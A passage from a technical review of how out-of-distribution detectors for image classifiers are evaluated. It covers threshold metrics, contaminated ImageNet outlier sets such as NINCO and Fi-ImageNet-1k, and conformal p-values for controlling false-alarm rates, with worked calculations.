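But if the developer of B subtracts 0.48 from every score and divides by 0.04, the scores become 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the AUTC falls to 0.125, which is better than A's. B can still make the same decisions if its threshold is rescaled in the same way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes the AUTC. They also note that the AUTC weights false alarms and misses equally, and suggest reporting the two areas separately.

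A detector can also have the better AUTC but do worse at the threshold in use. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had the better AUTC, at 26.4% against 33.6% for ODIN, but ODIN had the higher AUROC and, at 95% acceptance, missed less than a third as many outliers. SNGP's AUTC was better because its scores for in-distribution images averaged about 0.03, compared with 0.45 for ODIN.

There is a good case for keeping threshold-free measures such as the AUROC, because the people who run a benchmark do not know whether a future user can tolerate false alarms on one input in ten or one in ten thousand. A comparison at a 5% false-alarm rate may mislead either user. The AUROC is a fair way to compare scores in this situation because it depends only on their order, so rescaling them cannot improve it.

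A developer who knows how the detector will be used needs more than the AUROC, which also covers thresholds with false alarm rates that no user would accept. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared IN1k-OOD, an existing outlier set for ImageNet classifiers, with their own set of 655 ImageNet validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes. The best AUROC was 83.3% on the existing set and 84.2% on the new one, but the lowest miss rate, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, was 48.2% on the existing set and 65.0% on the new one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore want testers to also report both error rates at a single fixed threshold for all outlier sets.

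### Means, worst cases and full tables

Even with a shared threshold, the average miss rate across test sets can mislead. If a detector misses 5% of the outliers in a far set and 60% in a near set, its mean miss rate is 32.5%. That would match its miss rate in use only if both kinds of outlier were equally common. If nine in ten outliers were like those in the far set, the detector would miss 10.5% overall, and if nine in ten were like those in the near set, it would miss 54.5%.

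The mean also depends on which sets the tester includes and how they are grouped. Over the five ImageNet sets in the table of results, the mean miss rate was 48.4% for PRISM and 51.2% for MDS++. If the near and far groups have equal weight, the means are almost equal, at 53.0% and 53.4%. Krumpl and colleagues add a third group of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. PRISM caught every image in this group, and its mean fell to 35.4%, against 42.3% for MDS++. Adding the group widened the gap between the two detectors from 0.4 to 6.9 points.

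The ranking reverses when the detectors are compared on their worst test set. For both, that was SSB-hard, where PRISM missed 83% of the outliers and MDS++ missed 69%. Haroush and colleagues report the worst case as a minimum detection rate. The worst case is useful to someone who knows which kinds of outlier to expect but not how common each will be, because the miss rate for a mixture cannot exceed the miss rate for the hardest kind in it.

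However, the worst-case result does not reflect progress on the other test sets, and a single set with many wrong labels can determine it. Adding a test set can worsen this result but never improve it, so worst-case results from benchmarks with different test sets are not comparable.

The full table keeps every result, and a reader who expects mostly one kind of outlier can look at the row for that kind. But the table is large, because 23 detectors on the 17 combinations above make 391 figures. To condense such results, Krumpl and colleagues also averaged each detector's rank over 140 tests, which included medical and industrial images. PRISM came first, with an average rank of 3.0, but a rank does not show how many outliers a detector will miss. It is best to publish the full table and quote the worst case next to the mean.

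### How many alarms are genuine

Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, and one input in a thousand is an outlier. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 outliers, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, or 4,995 false alarms. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, about 1.6%, are genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

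Precision is much higher on benchmarks because they contain so many outliers. OpenOOD pairs the 49,000 images of SSB-hard with 45,000 in-distribution test images. On these images, the same detector would raise 39,200 genuine alarms and 2,250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be genuine. We can therefore infer little about a detector's precision in use from its precision on a benchmark.

The best threshold depends on how common outliers are and on what each error costs. If π is the share of outliers among the inputs, the expected cost per input is:

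π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that raising the threshold would reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% but increase the miss rate from 20% to 40%. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, the higher threshold produces 3,996 fewer false alarms and 20 more misses per 100,000 inputs, so it is better unless a miss is more than about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If one input in ten is an outlier, it produces 3,600 fewer false alarms but 2,000 more misses, so the lower threshold is better if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad.

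A developer can make this calculation for each outlier set, but combining the results requires an estimate of how often each kind of outlier will occur. The benchmark cannot provide that estimate, because the size of a test set reflects only how many images somebody collected.

### Variation behind a single figure

Each figure in the full table is also uncertain, partly because it depends on which test images were chosen. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that, for a fixed detector and threshold, the standard error of a miss rate from n independent images is at most 1/(2√n), or just under 2 percentage points for 655 images. They checked this by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of 14 larger outlier sets. The miss rates typically varied by less than 2 points from sample to sample, much less than between sets.

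Training the network again can make a much larger difference. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) compared seven detectors using several measures, including the area under the precision-recall curve. When they changed only the random choice of outlier images, no detector's area varied by more than 1.4 points, and the ranking hardly changed.

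Szyc and colleagues then varied the split of the in-distribution images into training and test sets. For a small network trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the outliers, the Mahalanobis score's area varied by 23 points. The score was the best of the seven detectors with one split and the worst with another, although the standard deviation of the network's classification accuracy was only half a point. In another experiment, they changed only the random seed for training. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the outliers, the area for KNN varied by 44.5 points.

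Classification accuracy can stay the same because it depends only on which known class gets the highest output. Training does not control how the network responds to images of house numbers it never sees, and two equally accurate networks may respond to them quite differently. But the effect varies between datasets. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the energy score ranked first with every split.

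OpenOOD's results for the CIFAR collections are averages over three training runs, but those for the full ImageNet come from a single network. For the energy score, Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.5% on the far sets with a ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with different published weights and got an average of 51.4% on the same three sets, hardly better than guessing. A developer should therefore repeat the test on the network they will use.

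A random sample can also miss rare failures. If a detector wrongly accepts one house number in 5,000, a test on 1,000 of them has an 82% chance of finding no errors. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for such failures directly in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. They use a generative model, a network that produces new images, to make plausible outliers, and a random search to find the ones the detector most confidently classifies as in-distribution.

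The search can reveal a weakness that a fixed test set does not expose. It cannot estimate the miss rate, because it selects images that the detector misses, and these may be very rare in use. If the search finds nothing, the detector may be sound, or the generative model may be unable to produce the images that the detector would miss.

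## Wrongly labelled images in the test sets: ImageNet

Wrong labels in a test set can distort a miss rate far more than chance variation does. When a supposed outlier shows one of the known classes, accepting it is correct but counts as a miss. ImageNet is especially prone to this because its 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to collect photographs without any of them.

### ImageNet classes among the outliers

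For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. They treated an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and ignored unclear images. They released the genuine outliers from eleven of the samples, 151 to 383 images from each. Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran their 21 detectors on the full sets and on these cleaned samples, using the EVA02-L classifier. All figures in the table are percentages, and each miss rate is for the detector that did best on that set.

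| Outlier set | Images showing an ImageNet class | Lowest miss rate, full set | Lowest miss rate, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| COOD | 38.2 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
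| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has a class of hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit ImageNet's mushroom class. In other cases the class doesn't overlap, but some of its images contain an ImageNet object, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among the striped textures, so removing the overlapping classes is not enough. After other researchers dropped four categories from Textures, including honeycombs and cobwebs, 20% of the remaining images still showed an ImageNet class.

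Researchers still use the contaminated sets. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested their detector on ImageNet-O and other sets, and described each set as having no categories in common with the in-distribution data.

### How contamination changes the miss rate

Let m be the true miss rate and c the share of supposed outliers that are really in-distribution. If the detector accepts 95% of those, as it does with other in-distribution images, then:

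measured miss rate = (1 − c) × m + 0.95 × c

Suppose c is 20% and the measured miss rate is 30%. The hidden in-distribution images contribute 0.95 × 20%, or 19 points. The other 11 points come from the genuine outliers, which make up 80% of the set, so the true miss rate is 11/0.8, or 13.75%. A detector that caught every genuine outlier would still have a measured miss rate of 19%.

The results in the table do not fit the 95% assumption. On Places, under the formula, even a perfect detector would have a measured miss rate of at least 57%, but the best detector's rate was 25.3%. Nine of the eleven sets show the same contradiction. Detectors evidently accept the hidden images less often than ordinary ImageNet photographs, probably because the known object is often small, partly covered or in the background.

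If 0.95 is replaced with an unknown acceptance rate, that rate can be estimated from the full and cleaned results. For ImageNet-O, Textures and IN1k-OOD, where the same detector did best on both versions, this gives acceptance rates of about 41%, 55% and 75%, though these are rough because the cleaned samples are small. With an acceptance rate of 60%, the true miss rate in the example would be 22.5% instead of 13.75%. Knowing c is therefore not enough to correct a published result, so testers have to remove the wrongly labelled images and repeat the test.

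Contamination can also reverse a comparison between detectors, because a better network is more likely to recognise the hidden object. Suppose 40% of the supposed outliers are in-distribution. Detector A misses 10% of the genuine outliers and accepts 90% of the hidden in-distribution images, so its measured miss rate is 42%. Detector B misses 15% of the genuine outliers but accepts only 50% of the hidden images, so its measured miss rate is 29%. B looks much better, although A is better at both rejecting genuine outliers and accepting in-distribution images.

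About 42% of the images in SSB-hard are in-distribution, which casts some doubt on the worst-case comparison in the OpenOOD results, where PRISM missed 83% of the set and MDS++ missed 69%. If PRISM accepted the in-distribution images 34 percentage points more often than MDS++ did, that alone would explain the difference.

Whether a detector should accept such images also depends on what the system is for. Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. Flying foxes are not an ImageNet class, but oranges are. A vision transformer, a type of image network, classified the photograph as "orange" with high confidence. That is correct if the system should name anything in the picture, but an alarm would be more useful to someone who wants to identify the animal.

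### A set checked image by image

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built a replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They began with candidate classes, mostly from Species, and rejected any that could fit even one of the synonyms in an ImageNet label. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's label includes "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species.

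They then looked at every image in the remaining classes, with a classifier's top five predictions shown to remind them what to look for. They removed images with a visible ImageNet object, images they were unsure about, and images that did not show the outlier itself, such as animal tracks. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 came from Species and the rest came from collections of food, places and household objects, or from the web. Seeing the predictions may have made them more likely to miss objects that the classifier had missed.

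Because the images are sorted into classes, a tester can see which kinds of outlier a detector misses. The best combination in the study was the Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Its miss rate averaged 27.5% over the 64 classes, but ranged from zero for California pitcher plants to 98% for Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions. It also missed 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble ImageNet's bagels. These mistakes are avoidable, since a transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the seals correctly.

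### Black images and other simple tests

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on individual parts of a program. Each consists of 400 artificial images of one kind, such as plain black, plain white, a single shade of grey, coloured stripes or random noise. Any good detector should reject them. A covered lens or a broken camera can produce similar images.

A detector fails a unit test if it misses more than 10% of the test's images, with the threshold still set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures separately from the average miss rate. If black images were one class among 65, missing all of them would raise the average by at most about 1.5 points.

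The table gives miss rates, in per cent, for a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which the training images mainly vary.

| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes | NINCO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Maximum softmax probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 51.9 |
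| Transformer | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Transformer | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0 | 32.6 |
| ConvNeXt | Maximum softmax probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 47.2 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 |

With the ConvNeXt, ViM did better than the maximum softmax probability on real photographs but accepted every black image. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a variant of the Mahalanobis score each failed several unit tests with at least 21 of 26 networks. The Mahalanobis score passed all 17 tests with the transformer, so the result depends on the combination of score and network.

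The 400 black images differ only in size, so testing a detector on them amounts to little more than one trial. The test can expose a failure, but a detector that passes may still accept a nearly black image with a few bright pixels.

### Outliers among the validation images

Labelling errors also affect the in-distribution images. ImageNet's creators searched the web for photographs of each class and asked people to check them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that these annotators only had to confirm or reject a single proposed label. If they were shown a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, and asked whether it was a weasel, they might well say yes.

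In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no ImageNet class. Dataset creators can avoid errors on this scale by taking the photographs themselves under controlled conditions. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images of materials such as grain, inspectors found unexpected objects in only 25 of 63,936 images (0.04%), although they could have missed cases where one variety was labelled as a similar one.

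Rozumnyi and colleagues turned ImageNet's errors into an outlier set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. They started with 2,597 validation images that the relabelling project had marked as "uncertain" or "no ImageNet-1k class". For each image, their annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4, which could pick an ImageNet class or suggest another name
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph and its caption
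- the original label
- the ImageNet classes that a network matching images with text ranked closest
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label.

Two annotators independently labelled each image as an outlier, in-distribution or ambiguous. To call it an outlier, they had to name what it showed and find no ImageNet object anywhere in it. If they agreed, their label was final. Otherwise a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

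| Earlier verdict | Images | Outlier | In-distribution | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The first row is a reason to be cautious about expert labels in general. The earlier project had concluded that none of these 474 images showed an ImageNet class, but the new annotators found such a class in 42% of them. This check could not reveal the opposite mistake, where the earlier project wrongly concluded that an image did show an ImageNet class. If that project had also accepted the tayra as a weasel, the photograph would not have been among the 2,597.

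### The effect on the threshold

A tester who sets the threshold on the original validation images includes these outliers without knowing it. Let e be their share and M the fraction of them that the detector accepts. If the threshold accepts 95% of all the images, the acceptance rate A for genuine in-distribution images follows from:

(1 − e) × A + e × M = 0.95

The 655 certified outliers make up 1.31% of the validation images, and the best detectors accept about 65% of them. This gives an A of 95.4%, so the false alarm rate is 4.6% instead of 5%. If all 980 ambiguous images were also outliers and equally hard to detect, the false alarm rate would be 4.0%. The threshold is therefore slightly too high, which leads to more misses.

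The shift is larger for better detectors, because every outlier they flag in the validation set uses up part of the 5% allowance. With 1.31% outliers, a perfect detector would have an actual false alarm rate of 3.7%. Contamination also matters more for stricter targets. If the target is 1% and the detector catches 20% of the hidden outliers at that threshold, the actual false alarm rate is about 0.75%, a quarter below the target.

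In their own tests, Rozumnyi and colleagues removed both the outliers and the ambiguous images from the in-distribution data, leaving 48,365 images.

### Miss rates of 64% and 51%

Even the best combination of an ImageNet classifier and a detector missed 64.4% of the 655 certified outliers. The table compares the lowest miss rates on these outliers, in per cent, with those on NINCO and on ImageNet-OOD, another set whose creators inspected every image. DINOv3-7B is a much larger network trained without labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues added a final layer to it for the ImageNet classes.

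| Network | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.2 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 73.3 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| EVA02-L | 65.0 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4 | 18.1 | 38.4 |

The abstract describes Fi-ImageNet-1k as 3.8 times as hard as NINCO for state-of-the-art methods. That is the ratio for EVA02-L, but the ratio for ResNet50 is 1.35. Better networks have greatly reduced the miss rate on NINCO but have reduced it much less on Fi-ImageNet-1k. None of the 22 additional classifiers tested had a miss rate below 64.4% there.

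The abstract also states that no combination had a miss rate below 51%. This lower figure comes from networks that match images with text, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the 1,000 classes. The tester can add other names, called negative labels, and use their share of the total similarity as the score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 6 to "weasel", 1 to all other ImageNet names together and 1 to the negative labels. The score is 1/8, or 0.13. If the tester adds "tayra" to the negative labels, with a similarity of 12, the score rises to 13/20, or 0.65. The method therefore depends on having the right names among the negative labels.

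Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 lookalikes of each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names. Using these names as negative labels lowered the average miss rate of the eight networks to 58.6%, from 77.8% without negative labels. The best network, SigLIP2-g, missed 51.3%, or 51.2% when they added dictionary words. With the 522 correct names of the test outliers as negative labels, it missed only 6.0%. A deployed system could not use that list, but the result shows that the network can distinguish most of the images when given their names.

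The 51% may be somewhat optimistic, because the number of names was chosen after trying several on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself. GPT-5.4 also supplied descriptions to the annotators, so its vocabulary may match the certified labels better than another source's would. The lookalike names did worse than names from the dictionary on most other outliers, with average miss rates of 58.3% and 47.2% respectively over 13 older sets.

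### How much 655 images can show

If the images are independent, the 95% interval for a miss rate of 65% on 655 images is about 61% to 69%. That range is far too narrow for chance to explain the difference from NINCO.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also used their random samples of 655 images to rank the 21 detectors. The rankings closely matched those on the full sets, with average rank correlations of 0.95 or more, but they acknowledge that the samples may not separate the best detectors reliably. Because the experiment tests only random samples from one collection, it cannot show whether a different collection of labelling errors would give the same miss rate.

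The variety of the images matters as well as their number. Fi-ImageNet-1k has 522 kinds of outlier, and most of its images are the only one of their kind. NINCO has nine times as many images but only 64 kinds. For the transformer with the Mahalanobis score, treating all the NINCO images as independent gives an interval of about plus or minus 1 point. But the miss rates of the 64 kinds have a standard deviation of about 30 points. If we treat the kinds as a random sample of possible outliers, the standard error of their average is 30/√64, or 3.7 points, and the interval is plus or minus 7 points, which makes NINCO less precise than the smaller set.

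### Comparing detectors on the same images

With DINOv3-7B, the best detector missed 64.4% of the outliers and the next best missed 67.2%, a difference of 18 images. The two intervals overlap, but this does not show whether the difference is real, because both detectors were tested on the same images. Many of these images are easy or hard for both detectors, so only the outliers that one caught and the other missed help show which is better.

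A paired test uses only the images on which the two detectors disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30, with the better one correct on 24 and the other on 6. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.14%. If they disagree on 150 images, split 84 to 66, the better one is still correct on 18 more, but the probability is about 17%. Each detector's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a benchmark needs to publish each detector's decision on every image, or at least the number of disagreements.

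Choosing the best of 21 detectors on the test set also tends to make the chosen detector's miss rate look too low. Suppose all 21 have a true miss rate of 68%, and their results vary independently with a standard error of 1.8 points. The lowest measured miss rate would then average about 64.6%, although no detector is better than the others. In practice the bias is smaller, because detectors that use the same network on the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

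This bias makes Fi-ImageNet-1k look easier than it is, so it does not weaken the finding that the set is hard. But a developer who uses the best detector should expect it to do somewhat worse on new outliers of the same kind. A fair test would choose the detector on other outliers. For EVA02-L, the best detector on NINCO was Mahalanobis++, which was also one of the two best on Fi-ImageNet-1k, with a miss rate of 65.0%. The best detector on ImageNet-OOD was NECO, which missed 71.8% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, almost 7 points more than the published best result.

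### The images left out

The 980 ambiguous images are in neither the outlier set nor the in-distribution data. Leaving them out makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that the 65% miss rate applies only to outliers that trained annotators could name with the help of a search engine and a language model. A deployed detector also has to accept or reject images they could not name, including blurred photographs, damaged files and pictures with no clear object.

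If all 980 were outliers, the miss rate for EVA02-L would be between 26% and 86%, depending on how many of them the detector accepted. That is an extreme assumption, since many of them probably show an ImageNet class. Because their status is unknown, a tester can't calculate a miss rate for them, but can still report how often the detector flags them. Users may want a high flag rate here, because people also find these images hard to classify.

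### Labelling errors as a sample of outliers

Someone once mistook each image in Fi-ImageNet-1k for an example of an ImageNet class, so the set favours outliers that closely resemble the known classes. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images as close relatives of the class on the original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others resemble the labelled class only superficially, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

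It helps that the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k went through the same selection as the in-distribution images, because a detector is then much less likely to recognise them by their sharpness or style. Detectors may have done so with Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

But the training images went through that selection too, so the same mistakes probably occur among them. If these mistakes are as common there as in the validation set, about 17,000 of the 1.28 million training images are outliers. The actual number is uncertain because no one has checked the whole training set by hand. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that about 90% of the training labels agreed with a model's predictions, but a disagreement can be the model's mistake.

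A classifier may therefore have learned from its training data that tayras are weasels. A new photograph of a tayra is then an outlier because of its class, but it comes from the same distribution as the training images, so a detector that looks for unusual inputs is unlikely to flag it. Comparing the miss rate for kinds of outlier that occur in the training set with the rate for kinds that don't would show how much of the 65% has this cause.

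How much the figure matters to a developer depends on what users will photograph. EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ missed 65.0% of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k but only 5.8% of those in OpenImage-O, a varied collection of everyday pictures. If one outlier in twenty resembles those in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest are like OpenImage-O, the overall miss rate is about 9%. In an app for identifying animals, where perhaps half of the outliers are close relatives of known species, the miss rate would be about 35%.

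## How far one validation set can mislead about false alarms: house-number photographs

Even a validation set with every label correct is only a sample. If it happens to contain too few unusual inputs, the threshold will be too low and the detector will raise more false alarms than the tester planned. The likely size of this error depends only on the number of validation inputs and the target false-alarm rate, so a tester can calculate it in advance for any detector.

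### From ranks to p-values

The conformal p-value expresses the rank of a new input's score among the n validation scores:

p = (1 + number of validation scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few validation inputs looked as unusual as the new one. The formula adds 1 in both places to count the new input itself. Otherwise an input that scored higher than every validation input would have a p-value of zero, as though no in-distribution input could score so high.

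Suppose the nine validation scores are 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.23, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.71. For a new score of 0.60, one validation score is at least as high, so the p-value is 2/10, or 20%. For a new score of 0.50, two are, so the p-value is 3/10, or 30%.

If no two scores are equal, an exchangeable in-distribution input is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so its p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The probability of a p-value of a or less is therefore at most a, and ties can only lower it. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at most a thus has a false alarm probability of at most a, provided that the validation inputs were not used to train or tune it.

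This rule is equivalent to setting the threshold at the k-th lowest validation score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. In the example with nine scores and a target of 20%, k is 8, so the threshold is 0.55. The detector flags the input that scores 0.60 and accepts the one that scores 0.50, matching the p-values. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 951st lowest score, one place higher than in the first worked example.

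The direction of the inequality in the p-value formula depends on whether unusual inputs get higher or lower scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use scores that are lower for more unusual inputs, so they count the validation scores at or below the new one. Novello and colleagues print the same inequality even though their scores are higher for more unusual inputs. Taken literally, their formula would give the score of 0.60 a p-value of 90%. Their formula for the false alarm rate correctly counts the scores at or above the threshold.

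### The average over validation sets and the one in use

The 5% guarantee is an average over all the validation sets the tester might have drawn. Bates and colleagues imagine a company that acquires an expensive collection of normal examples, builds a detector with it, and uses the same collection for every future input. If the company's threshold is too low, it doesn't benefit from other companies' thresholds being too high.

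Each validation score has a tail probability, which is the probability that a new in-distribution input scores higher. The detector's true false alarm rate is the tail probability of the validation score used as the threshold. The tester does not know these probabilities, but if the inputs are independent and the scores continuous, the tail probabilities of n validation scores behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The tester can therefore calculate how much the false alarm rate varies between validation sets.

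The n − k validation scores above the threshold have smaller tail probabilities than the threshold does. The true false alarm rate therefore exceeds a given value r exactly when at most n − k validation scores have a tail probability of r or less. The chance that any one score does is r, so the number of such scores is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r.

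The false alarm rate then follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves the equivalent result for the share of inputs that a rule accepts. The mean is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and the standard deviation is about √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2)), so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many inputs.

The table applies this law to a 5% target. The middle columns are for the threshold that meets the target on average, and the last two are for a higher threshold that keeps the rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence.

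| Validation inputs | Scores above the threshold | Range of the true rate for 95% of validation sets | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Scores above the higher threshold | Average rate at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 1.1% to 11.7% | 43% | 0 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 44% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 48% | 38 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 499 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 49% | 463 | 4.6% |

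With 100 inputs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be almost double the target, and with 1,000 it could be about a quarter above it. More data make the excess smaller, but the chance of exceeding 5% at all stays close to one half however large the set is. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the average rate equals the target exactly only if (n + 1)(1 − a) is a whole number. With 100 inputs this value is 95.95, and rounding it up lowers the average rate to 4.95%.

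Stricter targets need more data, because the spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to 1/√(na), where n is the number of validation inputs and a is the target rate. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with 1,600 validation inputs. If the target is 10%, the true false-alarm rate has about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 12%. If the target is 1%, the true rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%, which is 50% above the target.

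Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simpler bound. The probability that the false alarm rate exceeds its target by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). The bound is safe but often far too pessimistic. For n = 1,000 inputs, a target of 5% and an excess of two percentage points, it gives 45%, whereas the Beta law gives about 0.4%.

### Fifty-three validation sets of house numbers

A tester normally has only one validation set and cannot see what results others would have given. Novello and colleagues could compare many sets because SVHN includes more than 530,000 extra photographs of house numbers. They divided these into 53 validation sets of 10,000 images. For each set, they calculated p-values for the other 520,000 or so images and measured the fraction that were 10% or less, which is the false alarm rate for a target of 10%.

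The Beta law predicts an average of 10.0% and a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points, so 95% of such sets should give a rate between 9.4% and 10.6%. Novello and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the 53 measured rates, and its parameters were very close to the predicted ones. There were enough test images for this comparison, since chance variation among them shifts each rate by only about 0.04 points.

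Fifty-three sets determine the standard deviation only to within about 10%, so the experiment could not have detected a small departure from the law. The test was also fairly easy, because the law is a theorem that holds whenever its assumptions do, and all the images came from one collection. House numbers from a different city or camera might not have satisfied those assumptions.

A more typical tester has a validation set and a test set. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that finite sampling then affects the measured false alarm rate twice. The validation set determines the true rate, and the test set adds error to its measurement. OpenOOD uses 1,000 validation and 9,000 test images for CIFAR-10. With a target of 5%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points from the validation set and 0.2 from the test set.

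The test set is therefore large enough to reveal a threshold that is off by chance. If the detector flags 6.1% of the test images, the true rate is probably between 5.6% and 6.6%.

### Why 59 inputs are the minimum

To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate of the detector in use is at most 5%, the tester has to set the threshold higher than the guarantee on the average rate requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to find the stricter target needed. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to calculate how large a validation set has to be for a chosen confidence.

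The highest threshold that the validation data can supply is their maximum score. The false alarm rate at that threshold exceeds 5% only if all n validation scores fall below the 95th percentile of in-distribution scores, which happens with probability 0.95 to the power n. This probability is 5.1% for 58 inputs and 4.8% for 59, so the validation set needs at least 59 inputs to keep it below 5%. The rule of three uses the same calculation, applied here to validation inputs instead of outliers.

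The 19 inputs that are enough for the average guarantee leave a 38% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5%.

Using the minimum of 59 validation inputs also makes the detector miss outliers that a threshold with a false alarm rate closer to the limit would have caught. With the threshold at the inputs' maximum score, the average false alarm rate is only 1.7%, about a third of what the tester was willing to accept. The average rises to 3.9% with 1,000 inputs and to 4.6% with 10,000, so more validation data improve detection even though the guarantee stays the same.

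### What randomisation can do for small sets

A small validation set also limits how small a p-value can be. With 50 validation inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or 2.0%, so a detector with a target false-alarm rate of 1% never raises an alarm. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, examine a remedy called smoothing. If A of the n validation scores are higher than the new score and none are equal to it, the smoothed p-value is (A + U)/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1.

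An input that scores above all 50 validation inputs then has a p-value between 0 and 2.0%, and a detector with a 1% target flags it about half the time. The average false alarm rate is exactly 1%, but two identical inputs can get different decisions, which may be hard to justify to a user.

Deng and Fu tested this with artificial scores. All scores came from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for in-distribution scores and mean 1.5 for outlier scores. They compared ordinary and smoothed p-values with the exact tail probabilities, which are known in this simulation. The table shows the percentage of outliers flagged, based on 4,000 tests per row, each with a new validation set.

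| Validation inputs | Target | Ordinary p-value | Smoothed p-value | Exact tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| 50 | 5% | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| 500 | 1% | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 500 | 5% | 44 | 44 | 44 |

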